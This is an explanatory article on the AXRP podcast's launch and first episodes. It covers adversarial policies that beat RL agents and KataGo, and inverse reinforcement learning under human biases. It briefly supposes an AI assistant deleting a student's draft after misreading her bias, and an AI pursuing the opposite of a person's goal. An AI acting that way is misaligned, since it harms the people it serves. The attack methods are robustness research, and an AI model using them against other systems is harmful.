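# The launch of the AI X-risk Research Podcast in December 2020 and its first three episodes

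## The podcast, its aims and its setting at Berkeley

The AI X-risk Research Podcast, or AXRP (pronounced "axe-urp"), is an interview series about research that might make advanced artificial intelligence less dangerous. Daniel Filan started it in December 2020, when he was a PhD candidate at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), a research group at the University of California, Berkeley. The first three episodes came out together. In each, Filan interviews a CHAI colleague about one paper: Adam Gleave on policies trained to beat a single opponent, Rohin Shah on learning a person's goals and biases at the same time, and Andrew Critch on an AI system that serves people who disagree.

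"X-risk" is short for existential risk. In *About*, the podcast's description of itself, Filan hopes that each conversation will give a sense of why the paper exists and how it might reduce the risk of AI causing an existential catastrophe, which he defines as "permanently and drastically curtailing humanity's future potential". This definition includes human extinction, but also a future in which people survive under, say, a dictatorship that nobody can ever remove. A paper about simulated football players needs an argument connecting it to such a catastrophe before it counts as x-risk research, and Filan asked each of his first three guests for that argument in one form or another.

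### Launch and recording

The audio feed, AXRP (2020), and the transcripts on the podcast's website date all three episodes 11 December 2020. The *AXRP* page on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish and argue, dates Filan's announcement 23 December, which fits its opening holiday greeting, and his posts of the three transcripts 29 December. So the files probably went up on the 11th and the public launch came on the 23rd. In the short announcement, Filan promised interviews with a researcher about a paper they had written, covering the ideas in it and why they matter, with transcripts online for people who would rather read.

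The conversations were probably recorded about half a year before the December 2020 launch. Gleave told Filan (2020) that he had presented his paper at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, only "a couple of months ago". *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, 2020) gives April 2020 as its publication date, which suggests that they spoke around June. Filan (2020) introduced Shah as "soon to be a research scientist at DeepMind", and Shah was still waiting to hear whether NeurIPS, another big conference, would accept a paper of his. NeurIPS announced its 2020 decisions in September, so a summer recording fits. Critch's episode is harder to date. Filan mentions a rule that NeurIPS introduced for 2020, and Critch says he had just finished "a giant document".

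The mid-2020 recording date remains an inference, but it affects how to read the transcripts. When Gleave says he knows of no published follow-up to his paper, he is most likely speaking two or three months after the conference, not in December.

### CHAI and the first guests

Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-author of the standard AI textbook, founded CHAI in 2016 and was leading it when the podcast began. The centre aims to turn AI research toward systems that are provably beneficial to people. Much of its work starts from the idea that a machine should be unsure what people want and learn this from them, rather than take its objective as given.

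CHAI's January 2021 notice, *Daniel Filan Launches AI X-risk Research Podcast*, lists the guests on the first three episodes as CHAI researchers. Gleave and Shah were graduate students, and Critch was a research scientist. Russell was Gleave's adviser and co-wrote both Gleave's paper and Critch's. He did not co-write Shah's paper, which Shah wrote with Noah Gundotra, Pieter Abbeel and Anca Dragan, but he was among the professors Shah worked with.

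Filan already knew the research area. CHAI (2018) reports that he spoke to about 30 students at a summer school in August 2018 about inverse reinforcement learning, the subject of Shah's paper, which means inferring a person's goals from their behaviour. Earlier that summer he had spent time at a fellowship programme, where he and other researchers discussed problems in AI alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue what people actually want. His background shows in his questions, as when he asks Gleave about the experiments in section 5 of the paper, and asks Shah why section 5.2 reads more like ordinary experimental science than most machine-learning papers do.

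An interviewer who shares his guests' premises may not think to question them. Filan pressed all three guests on particular points, sometimes hard. But a listener in December 2020 heard four people from one research group, none of whom doubted that the group was working on the right problems.

### The format and its forerunners

Podcast interviews about a single paper existed before Filan's. In TWIML AI's *Adversarial Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning Agents with Sandy Huang & Ian Goodfellow* (2018), an episode of a general machine-learning podcast, the two guests discuss one of their papers. Gleave names Huang's research as prior work in his AXRP episode. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, already had a podcast on alignment, hosted by Lucas Perry, and Shah had been a guest. That episode, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and the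 State of AI Alignment with Rohin Shah*, covers systematic bias in inverse reinforcement learning, which is close to the topic of Shah's AXRP episode. It also covers the method's philosophical problems, Shah's view of the whole field and what he had changed his mind about. It surveys one researcher's opinions, whereas AXRP episodes mostly discuss one piece of work.

Shah wrote the weekly Alignment Newsletter, which summarised recent work in the field and was also available in audio. Its items were meant to be brief, whereas the transcripts of the first three AXRP episodes each take about half an hour to read, by LessWrong's estimate.

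Each AXRP episode focused on a single paper, included a question about existential risk and came with a full transcript. The guest usually summarised the paper first. Filan and the guest then discussed its assumptions and experiments, and Filan ended by asking what had come of it and how listeners could follow the guest's research. Critch had proved his main theorem in 2017 and Shah's paper had appeared in 2019, so Filan could ask how other researchers had reacted, and Shah could say at the outset that he no longer agreed with his original motivation.

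Filan came closest to stating the podcast's purpose on air in the Gleave episode. Gleave had complained that the research community has "too much of a taste" for flashy results. His work on adversarial policies, which had striking videos, drew plenty of attention, while other papers of his that he thought equally important technically drew far less. He said that five years earlier, most people interested in deep learning could have fitted in one room and read every paper. Now nobody could keep up with the papers from a single conference, and the field had no good way of sorting them. Filan agreed that finding relevant research is hard. The most reliable method he knew was the local Slack group (a shared workplace chat), where colleagues pass on what struck them in their reading. He hoped the podcast could "do something similar".

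This is a modest ambition and a fairly accurate description of the first three episodes, which let outsiders hear the kind of talk that went on inside one lab. It has a weakness as an answer to Gleave, because a local chat group finds the papers its members already know about, and the first three papers all came from that lab.

### The podcast after 2020

The podcast soon had guests from outside CHAI. In February 2021, Evan Hubinger discussed learned optimisation, the possibility that training produces a system with goals of its own. Vanessa Kosoy discussed infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical theory of reasoning under deep uncertainty, in March, and Beth Barnes discussed using debate to supervise AI systems in April.

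The subject matter widened too. *About* still describes conversations with researchers "about their papers", while Filan now writes on the website's front page that they are "about their research". The podcast's scope had widened before the wording changed. Katja Grace discussed AI's future and impacts in July 2021, Paul Christiano discussed existential risk in general that December, and later episodes covered liability law, AI-enabled coups and property rights for AI systems. Episodes also got longer. Peter Salib's, on legal rights for AI, lasts three hours and 22 minutes, although Filan also released nine much shorter interviews between November 2024 and March 2025.

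The podcast remained a small operation. *About* lists no editor for the first three episodes. Finan Adamson edited from February 2021, Jack Garrett from March 2022 and Kate Brunotts from October 2024, and Amber Dawn Ace began helping with transcripts in August 2022. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) grant list includes $5,280 to Filan for technical support. In the same round, the fund, which is part of the effective altruism movement, gave CHAI $48,000 to hire research engineers. Filan also accepts donations from listeners through Patreon and Ko-fi.

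He finished his doctorate in 2024. According to METR's *Daniel Filan* page, he was a senior research manager at MATS, which trains new AI safety researchers, and then worked on risk assessment at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He has since left METR.

By 7 September 2026 the feed of Filan's *AXRP* held 63 items, made up of 59 interviews and four announcements. The episode numbers run lower because the short episodes all share the number 38 and one episode is numbered 7.5. The latest episode is from the start of August 2026. In *50*, Filan (2026) talks for two hours and forty minutes with Eli Lifland about *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario, with forecasts, of how superhuman AI might arrive and what might follow. This is very different from a conference paper with a theorem or a table of win rates, but Filan's method has changed less. Filan still begins by asking what the work is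 and what it was meant to do.

There are few public signs of an audience, and most come from people already in the field. On LessWrong, where readers vote on posts, the announcement has 54 points. The first three transcripts have 12, 13 and 27 points and five comments in total, all on Gleave's. Hubinger's episode has 43 points and ten comments, and Kosoy's led to a "watch/discuss party" whose page has 45 comments. On Apple Podcasts in the United States, *AXRP* has nine ratings, averaging 4.4 out of 5. These numbers suggest a specialist readership that engages more with some episodes than others, but they are too small to show much about the podcast's influence.

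### Reinforcement learning in one small example

All three papers use terms from reinforcement learning (RL), in which a system learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a high total reward. A toy example is enough to define these terms.

An imaginary delivery robot starts on square 2 of a row of five squares, numbered 1 to 5. At each step it tries to move left or right. The move works nine times in ten; otherwise the robot stays where it is. A small parcel worth 1 point lies on square 1, and a large parcel worth 3 points lies on square 5. The run ends when the robot reaches either parcel.

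This is a Markov decision process (MDP), the standard model of sequential choice. Its *states* are the five squares and its *actions* are left and right. Its *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state. For example, the action "right" moves the robot from square 2 to square 3 with probability 0.9 and leaves it on square 2 with probability 0.1. Its *reward function* defines the robot's goal by scoring states or actions. Here it gives 1 for reaching square 1, 3 for reaching square 5 and 0 for anything else. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current square and action.

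A *policy* is the rule by which the robot picks an action, or a probability for each action, from what it has observed. "Always go right" is a policy, and so is "toss a coin at every step". To compare policies, researchers add up the reward each one earns on average, usually counting later rewards for less:

$$V^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t \geq 1} \gamma^{t} r_t\right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that measures patience. Without slips, going left earns 1 point after one step, worth $\gamma$, and going right earns 3 points after three steps, worth $3\gamma^3$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth 2.19, so the robot should go right. With $\gamma = 0.5$, left is worth 0.5 and right is worth 0.375, so it should go left. Slips lower the values for $\gamma = 0.9$ to about 0.89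 and 2.12, so the robot should still go right.

So the same parcels can produce opposite behaviour. An onlooker who sees the robot go left cannot tell whether it prefers the small parcel or is just impatient, and Shah's paper is about the same problem when the one being observed is a human. In a variation that illustrates Critch's paper, two people own the robot. They may disagree about the reward function, because they want different parcels, or about the facts, because they both want the large parcel but think it is in different places.

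An RL algorithm usually isn't given the transition probabilities or the locations of the rewards at the start. It tries actions and shifts the policy toward those that bring more reward. In problems too large for a table of squares, a neural network takes in the observation and outputs the action, and its behaviour in situations that training didn't cover is unpredictable. Suppose a second robot on the row can block the first. If the second robot's policy is fixed, the first can treat it as part of the environment, like the slippery floor, and learn by ordinary RL how to get past it, which is the arrangement Gleave's attack uses.

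## Adam Gleave on policies trained to defeat one opponent

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning system get it wrong. In the best-known case, adding faint noise to a photograph of a panda makes an image classifier give it a different label, though a person still sees the same panda. Sandy Huang, Jernej Kos and others later applied the idea to reinforcement learning, making an agent act badly by adding noise to the images it receives.

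Gleave thought this work gave the attacker the wrong powers. Anyone who can rewrite a robot's sensor readings, he told Filan, has much easier ways to break the robot. A pedestrian can step into the road and change what a self-driving car's camera records, but can't edit single pixels or make a building vanish. A trader can place orders that show up in a rival's market data, but can't alter anyone else's orders. In the paper Gleave discussed on the podcast, the attacker is therefore another agent in the same environment. It can change what its opponent, the victim, observes, but only by moving its own body.

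### The victim as part of the environment

The setting is a two-player game with a set of states. Each player has its own actions and its own reward function. A transition function $T$ gives the probability of each next state once both players have acted. The subscript $\alpha$ marks the adversary and $\nu$ the victim. The attack needs one big assumption, which is that the victim's policy $\pi_\nu$ no longer changes. The victim then becomes part of the environment, like the blocking robot in the earlier example, and the game shrinks to an ordinary single-player MDP:

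$$T_\alpha(s, a_\alpha) = T(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu), \qquad R'_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, s') = R_\alpha(s, a_\alpha, a_\nu, s'), \qquad a_\nu \sim \pi_\nu(\cdot \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $s'$ the next one, and $a_\alpha$ and $a_\nu$ are the two players' actions. The last expression means that the victim draws its action from the probabilities its fixed policy assigns in state $s$. $R_\alpha$ is the adversary's reward in the original game. $T_\alpha$ and $R'_\alpha$ are the transitions and rewards of the new MDP, with the victim's behaviour built in. The attacker looks for the policy $\pi_\alpha$ that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

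$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R'_\alpha\left(s^{(t)}, a_\alpha^{(t)}, s^{(t+1)}\right)$$

where $t$ counts time steps and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The attacker may play the victim as often as it likes, but never sees the weights of the victim's neural network. It doesn't know $T_\alpha$ in advance either, so it has to use RL.

Freezing the victim is a strong assumption, and Gleave admitted some sympathy for that objection. If someone could give him retrograde amnesia and play chess against him again and again, he said, they would probably find a move that reliably made him do something stupid. His paper defends the assumption on the grounds that engineers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining can't introduce new faults.

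### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave attacked agents from OpenAI, where Trapit Bansal and colleagues had trained simulated robots to play two-player games. They trained the agents for between 680 and 1,360 million time steps using self-play, in which an agent plays against copies or earlier versions of itself or its opponent. Gleave told Filan that using somebody else's agents meant nobody could blame the results on how he had trained them.

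He used four games. In Kick and Defend, one humanoid takes a penalty kick and another keeps goal. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between humanoids, and Sumo Ants is the same contest between four-legged robots.

Each adversary began as a randomly initialised network and received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a tie. Its training took 20 million steps, under 3% as many as the victim's, and about eight hours on four processor cores. Gleave hadn't expected this to work, because a new network that always loses gets very little to learn from, but his co-author Michael Dennis was, in Gleave's word, "stubborn" enough to keep trying.

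In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary wins 86% of episodes, compared with 47% for the normal blocker. The adversary drops to the ground, contorts its limbs and never stands up, and the runner falls over without any contact. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also lies on the ground, and the kicker fails to score.

The results in Sumo Humans are mixed. A wrestler that falls over loses at once, so the adversary can't lie down. It learns to kneel in the middle of the ring instead. One of the three victims falls over in 88% of matches while trying to tackle it. The adversary wins only 62% and 45% of matches against the other two, less than OpenAI's ordinary wrestlers do.

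The rules of the two games where the attack worked better also favour it, because a blocker or goalkeeper wins by default if the other robot malfunctions. Filan noticed that the adversary in the football videos was always the goalkeeper. Gleave replied that his team had tried both roles early on and got better results with the goalkeeper. An adversarial kicker would have to disrupt the goalkeeper and still score, and he suspected that such a policy exists but would be much harder to train.

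### Why the victims fail

In the most telling test, Gleave and his co-authors blindfolded the victim by replacing its observations of the opponent's position with a constant, typical value, leaving its network unchanged. In You Shall Not Pass, the blindfolded runner beats the adversary 99% of the time, but it loses 78% of games against the normal blocker, compared with 47% for the sighted runner. So the adversary wins through what the runner observes, not by getting in the way.

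Any strange behavior might have the same effect, so the team also tested an opponent that moves at random and one that exerts no control. Both win less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, so strangeness alone doesn't explain the adversary's success in those games. In Kick and Defend they win 30% to 50%, so much of the adversary's success there may not depend on a clever attack.

Gleave also expected victims to be more vulnerable when the adversary controls more of what they observe. An ant's joint positions take 15 numbers to describe and a humanoid's take 24, and the attack works far less well in Sumo Ants. But Gleave conceded to Filan that ants have four legs and a low centre of gravity and hardly ever fall over, which could also explain the result. Filan proposed a match between an ant and a humanoid, which would help separate the two explanations, but Gleave had not run one.

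The team also recorded the activations (internal signals) of the victim's network and fitted a statistical model to those produced against a normal opponent. The adversary produces the least likely activations of any opponent. Gleave said on the podcast that random play produces much more likely activations, but his paper describes them as only slightly more likely. In Sumo Humans, some normal opponents produce activations as unlikely as those from random play. The analysis therefore confirms that something unusual happens inside the victim's network, but it explains much less than the blindfold does.

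Gleave's best guess was that self-play teaches a kicker to react to small cues, such as which way the goalkeeper is leaning. In his account, a contorted goalkeeper exaggerates such a cue, and the kicker overreacts and loses its balance. He said nobody really understood the mechanism yet.

### A cycle of winners

The win rates in You Shall Not Pass form a circle. The normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, the blindfolded runner beats the adversary, the adversary beats the sighted runner, and the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker. The game is therefore not transitive, meaning that players can't be ranked so that the higher-ranked one wins. Gleave said he would have guessed that a penalty shootout is mostly transitive, since he doesn't expect to beat a professional footballer.

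The usual proofs that self-play converges on good play assume transitivity or something close to it. Without transitivity, an agent can learn to beat its latest opponent while getting worse against an opponent from a hundred steps earlier.

Filan asked whether anyone can measure how non-transitive a game is. Gleave had no good answer, and doubted that it depends on the game alone. He gave the example of a perfect player with an added rule that makes it resign whenever it recognises one particular opponent. The game is unchanged, but a hopeless player can now beat a nearly perfect one. Self-play may accidentally produce a similar weakness, leaving the agent with no defence against a small set of possible opponents.

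Filan then suggested that if self-play consists of beating a fixed copy and then updating, many of its steps might only find a silly trick against that copy and learn to resist it. Gleave expected so, although his results didn't show it. He noted that self-play trains only briefly against each version of a changing opponent, whereas 20 million steps against one fixed victim come reasonably close to the best possible response. Filan added that a copy starts with the same blind spots as the original, while Gleave's adversaries start from random networks. Consistent with Filan's point, when Gleave's team began the attack from one of OpenAI's normal opponents, which already won often, further training brought no improvement.

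### A patch and a new attack

The obvious defence is to train the victim against the adversary. Gleave and his co-authors did this in You Shall Not Pass, and the adversary's win rate fell from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. One trained against both kept most of that skill, but the normal blocker's win rate still rose from 48% to 57%.

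The team then repeated the attack on the retrained runners. New adversaries won at least as often as the old one had, and they also beat the original runner. They won differently, by lying where the runner would trip over them. Gleave found this somewhat encouraging because the retrained runner no longer fell over just from seeing its opponent. He hoped that many rounds of such training, against a varied pool of opponents, would improve robustness more.

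### The case for worst-case testing

Gleave took up the subject because he was frustrated with how his field tests its work. Control theorists usually prove that a system will work under stated conditions, while reinforcement learning researchers train an agent and check whether it seems to behave. He stressed that OpenAI's team had evaluated its robots well by the field's standards, and had even applied random forces to them, which the robots withstood. He concluded that engineers can't rely on imagining the worst cases themselves and need an automated search for failures.

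Filan connected this work to existential risk by saying that people may one day use reinforcement learning to build AI with general, human-level abilities, and would need ways to test it before release. Gleave agreed that this was one of the more direct connections. He also hoped the work would help indirectly, by leading other researchers to see the problem and help solve it. But he said that if a training method inherently produces bad systems, tests are "only going to buy you time", and somebody has to find a better method.

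Filan asked whether flaws in present systems will matter if future ones are very different. Gleave called the concern legitimate and said it was a reason for some people to do more general theory. But he argued that today's doctoral students will carry an awareness of surprising failures into whatever they build later. He also said the cause of these failures isn't specific to one algorithm, because it arises whenever a powerful learner trains by self-play without seeing enough of the possible situations. He added that people he respects think adversarial examples will disappear once classifiers reach human-level accuracy on natural images.

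The first reply is hard to test. The second implies that much more capable systems trained by self-play will have the same flaw. Gleave's results couldn't show whether this is true, because his robots were worse than people at football.

### Go programs that search ahead

Gleave suspected that AlphaGo, the program that beat top human players at Go, would still be easy to attack if it used only its neural network, but much harder if it also searched ahead, because the attacker then has to fool it even after it "can see the consequences of taking a stupid action". Filan doubted that search removes the problem. He said that as an amateur Go player, he often loses to moves that look like a standard opening but need a different reply.

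Gleave later tested this himself. According to his CV, he co-founded FAR.AI, an AI safety research nonprofit, in January 2022 and became its chief executive. That year a team from FAR.AI, MIT and Berkeley attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) thank Filan in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* for analysing games and advising on the project's direction.

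KataGo combines a neural network with a search, and the number of "visits" per move measures how much it searches. The attacker had somewhat more access to its opponent than in the robot games. It still couldn't see the network's weights, but it could run the network on any position, and it did so in its own search to predict KataGo's replies.

Training the first adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When KataGo played without search, this adversary won 99.9% of games by getting it to pass too early under the computer rules. The team blocked that trick with a hand-written rule and attacked again. The second adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before.

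The ring attack won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo when KataGo played without search. Against the unpatched program it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best humans. It won 82% at a million visits and 72% at ten million, over 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on good consumer hardware. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Finbarr Timbers and others on a replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. A similar attack won 90% of games against the replica when it played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

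Gleave's forecast was right about the direction of the effect but too hopeful about its size. Search lowers the attack's win rate. The ring attack also took about 14% of KataGo's training compute, over a hundred times as much as the passing trick, although the patch accounted for some of that compute. But no practical amount of search made KataGo safe.

The non-transitive cycle appeared again, with KataGo beating the best professionals, the adversary beating KataGo, and human amateurs beating the adversary. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and he won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1, but he had a two-stone head start, according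 to a report in the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞, *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026).

### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its training games from ring positions. The old adversary soon lost almost every game. Wang and colleagues trained it further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits by using a slightly different ring. The same thing had happened with the retrained runners in 2020.

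Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), with Gleave as one of their advisers, tested three defences more thoroughly in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* and found that new adversaries could beat all three. The first defence was to train on many more ring positions, as newer versions of KataGo had done. The second was to train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The third was to replace KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a transformer, the type of network behind modern language models.

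| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by the defender | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Last attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
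| Transformer network | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The newly trained attacker in the table used under 5% of the defender's compute, but it won only 4% of games once the defender searched with 4,096 visits. FAR.AI's summary, *Beyond the Board*, reports that a ring attack's win rate against the December 2023 KataGo also fell with more search, from 65% at 4,096 visits to 27% at 65,536. Stopping any one known attack took little compute, but in the nine rounds, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as defending against them, which limited how many the defender could train on.

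Since the transformer failed as well, Tseng and colleagues think self-play is a likely cause. KataGo's developer gave a fuller explanation in a comment on the LessWrong version of *Beyond the Board*. Rings are rare in self-play, and they come in an enormous number of variants, depending on their size, contents and surroundings. KataGo encounters too few of them to learn to handle them all, and what it learns about ordinary fights doesn't carry over well. This leaves gaps, and an adversary needs to exploit only one. The explanation closely matches what Gleave told Filan in 2020 about self-play and inadequate coverage, and here the program was far better than any human.

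### Results from 2025 and 2026

Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used the same robot games in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*. They had a language model write a reward function for each victim, and trained the attacker further on the moments when a mistake would harm the victim most. They report success rates of 85% in You Shall Not Pass, 91% in Kick and Defend and 65% in Sumo Humans, compared with 51%, 68% and 37% for their rerun of Gleave's method. But Gleave's own adversary had won 86% of its games in You Shall Not Pass, so at least in that game the improvement may be partly due to a weak rerun.

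Gleave had studied only games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. His method fails in other games because an attacker whose only aim is a low score for the victim can simply refuse to cooperate. In the coin-collecting game of *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an attacker collects no coins, so every victim scores zero and the attack reveals nothing about the victim. The paper's method requires the attacker to act in a way that would be sensible with some partner. One attacker trained this way showed that a victim could cope only with partners who move past it clockwise.

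*When Actions Disappear* (2026) finds that self-play agents are brittle across five learning algorithms and seven environments, mostly card games. But its attacker can take away the victim's available moves, the sort of special power Gleave wanted to rule out.

Gleave told Filan that training against a varied population of opponents would probably produce more robust agents than plain self-play. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests this in the video game Street Fighter by training exploiters against frozen agents, much as Gleave did. Agents trained with population methods were mostly harder to exploit than one trained without a learning opponent, but the exploiters still found weaknesses in them.

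*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) reports a card-game experiment that bears on both the forecast about search and the case for worst-case testing. Agents that were closely matched against each other differed by 28 percentage points against a learner trained to exploit them, a difference the paper attributes to its search method. The measurement used only one training run per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

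## Rohin Shah on learning human biases and goals together

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) reverses RL by starting from observed behaviour and looking for a reward function that explains it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in 2000. According to the review *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), they wanted to model how people and animals learn, and to obtain reward functions for building agents that do a task well. A reward function can also be more useful than a copy of the behaviour. For example, if a street closes, a robot that has memorised a courier's turns is stuck, but one that has worked out the destination can look for another route.

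To get from behaviour to reward, the algorithm needs a rule connecting the two. The simplest is that the person acts optimally. A more forgiving and very common rule is that the person is Boltzmann-rational, choosing better actions with higher probability:

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{\beta Q(s,a')}}$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The number $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the best action. At $\beta = 0$ the person chooses at random, and when $\beta$ is large the person almost always picks the best action. Suppose the delivery robot from the earlier example chose between its two parcels this way, with $\beta = 1$ and values of 0.89 for the small parcel and 2.12 for the large one. It would choose the large parcel about 77% of the time.

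### Mistakes that repeat

The Boltzmann rule treats mistakes as noise, but many human mistakes are systematic. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) gives the example of a choice between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31 days. People typically choose the $110. Thirty days later, when the choice is $100 now or $110 tomorrow, some of them take the $100.

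Psychologists and economists model this with hyperbolic discounting, in which value falls steeply over the first days of waiting and more gently after that. One version of the formula is

$$\text{value} = \frac{\text{amount}}{1 + 0.2 \times \text{days}}$$

Today the $100 is worth 100/7, or 14.3, and the $110 is worth 110/7.2, or 15.3, so the agent prefers to wait. On day 30 the $100 is worth 100 and the $110 is worth only 110/1.2, or 91.7, so it prefers the $100. An agent with an ordinary discount factor $\gamma$ never switches like this, because one extra day multiplies the value by the same $\gamma$ whenever it comes.

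An algorithm that assumes mistakes are random will misjudge what such a person wants. If the delivery robot valued the large parcel at 2.12 and made only random mistakes, the chance of it picking the small one ten times in a row would be less than one in a million. The algorithm will infer that the robot values the small parcel more. It will likewise treat any mistake a person makes every time as something the person wants.

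Assuming the wrong bias can be just as bad. Shah and his co-authors imagine a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. The student shows the planning fallacy, a well-known tendency to underestimate how long work will take. An algorithm that assumes hyperbolic discounting instead might infer that the student enjoys long nights of writing. An assistant acting on this could delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

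### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Shah's idea was to learn the biases from data along with the goals. His paper describes a person by a reward function $r^*$ and a planner $D$. The planner takes a world model $w$ (the states, the actions, the transition probabilities and how far ahead to plan) and a reward function, and turns them into a policy:

$$\pi_D = D(w, r^*)$$

All the biases sit in $D$. An observer knows $w$ and $\pi_D$ and has to work out $r^*$ without knowing $D$.

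Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this is impossible without further assumptions. The proof takes two lines. Pick any reward function $r'$ and define a planner $D'$ that ignores the reward function and always produces $\pi_D$. Then

$$D'(w, r') = \pi_D = D(w, r^*)$$

so $r'$ explains the behaviour as well as $r^*$ does. Watching for longer won't help, since the proof already gives the observer the complete policy.

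Filan gave a less contrived example in the episode. Someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who pursues the opposite goal as badly as possible. An AI system that settled on the second explanation of a person's behavior would work toward the opposite of what that person wants.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that trying to rule out such explanations by preferring simple ones makes things worse. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation. A planner that always outputs the observed policy, paired with a reward of zero everywhere, takes hardly more code than the policy itself. So does a planner that picks the action with the biggest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the person happens to do. A sensible account of someone's goals and biases will probably be longer than either, and flipping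 the sign of both the planner and the reward adds almost no code. This part of the argument is less rigorous than the two-line proof, because program length depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that IRL needs "normative assumptions" about people's goals or planning, which observation can't supply.

### Two sets of assumptions

Shah suspected that the problem might matter less in practice if he added a few weak assumptions. Assumption 1 is that the person plans the same way in sufficiently similar tasks. To implement this, the code uses one neural network as the planner for every task and penalises large weights to keep it simple. Shah admitted to Filan that he couldn't formally define "the same", because a planner with a separate rule for every environment is technically still one planner.

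Assumption 1 doesn't rule out the perfectly bad planner with the opposite goal, so the paper adds one of two others: either the person is close to optimal (2a), or the observer knows the person's reward function for some of the tasks (2b). Filan thought 2b less unrealistic than it sounds, because economists can pay people in lottery tickets. Two tickets give twice the chance of winning, so to someone who maximises expected utility they are worth exactly twice as much as one, which isn't true of money.

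The planner has to be a network that can imitate planning. Shah and colleagues used a value iteration network, built to resemble a standard planning algorithm called value iteration. That algorithm gives each square of a grid a value and keeps updating it:

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \left[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s') \right]$$

where $T$ gives the transition probabilities. In words, a square is worth the reward for the best action there plus the discounted value of wherever that action is likely to lead. Since each move reaches only nearby squares, the sum is a weighted average over a small patch of the grid. Image-recognition networks compute such averages with convolutional layers, and they have another kind of layer that takes a maximum. A value iteration network stacks these layers, ten rounds of them in Shah's case, and learns the weights from data. If the weights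 come out slightly wrong, the network plans with a distorted picture of the world, which is how it can represent a bias.

Every step of such a network is differentiable, so the program can calculate how a small change in any weight or reward would change the predicted policy. It can therefore adjust either the planner or the rewards, holding the other fixed, until the prediction matches the person's behaviour.

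Algorithm 1 relies on assumptions 1 and 2b:

1. Train the planner on the tasks with known rewards.
2. Freeze the planner and adjust the rewards on the remaining tasks until it reproduces the person's behaviour there.

Algorithm 2 relies on assumptions 1 and 2a and needs no known rewards:

1. Generate random tasks, solve them optimally by ordinary value iteration, and train the planner to imitate the solutions.
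2. Freeze this near-optimal planner and use it to make a first guess at the person's rewards.
3. Starting from that planner and that guess, adjust both together until they reproduce the person's behaviour.

### The test on simulated people

The experiment used simulated people, whose true rewards the team knew. These simulated people moved around 14×14 grids with walls and seven squares that had positive or negative rewards. Each time they moved, they had some chance of slipping sideways.

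The team simulated five biases. A *naive* hyperbolic discounter heads for a large reward but stops at a small one on the way. A *sophisticated* one foresees the temptation and takes a longer, more dangerous route to avoid it. An *overconfident* agent underestimates the chance of slipping and walks close to danger, and an *underconfident* one makes needless detours. A *myopic* agent sees only nearby rewards. The team also simulated an optimal agent and a noisy Boltzmann version of all six, for a total of twelve demonstrators.

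Each run used 8,000 demonstrations, and the team averaged the results of ten runs with different random seeds. For Algorithm 1, 7,000 of the 8,000 came with known rewards, though Shah remembered the share as half when he spoke to Filan. The score is the reward a perfect planner earns by following the inferred rewards, as a percentage of the maximum possible. Shah said the score depended mostly on finding the best square.

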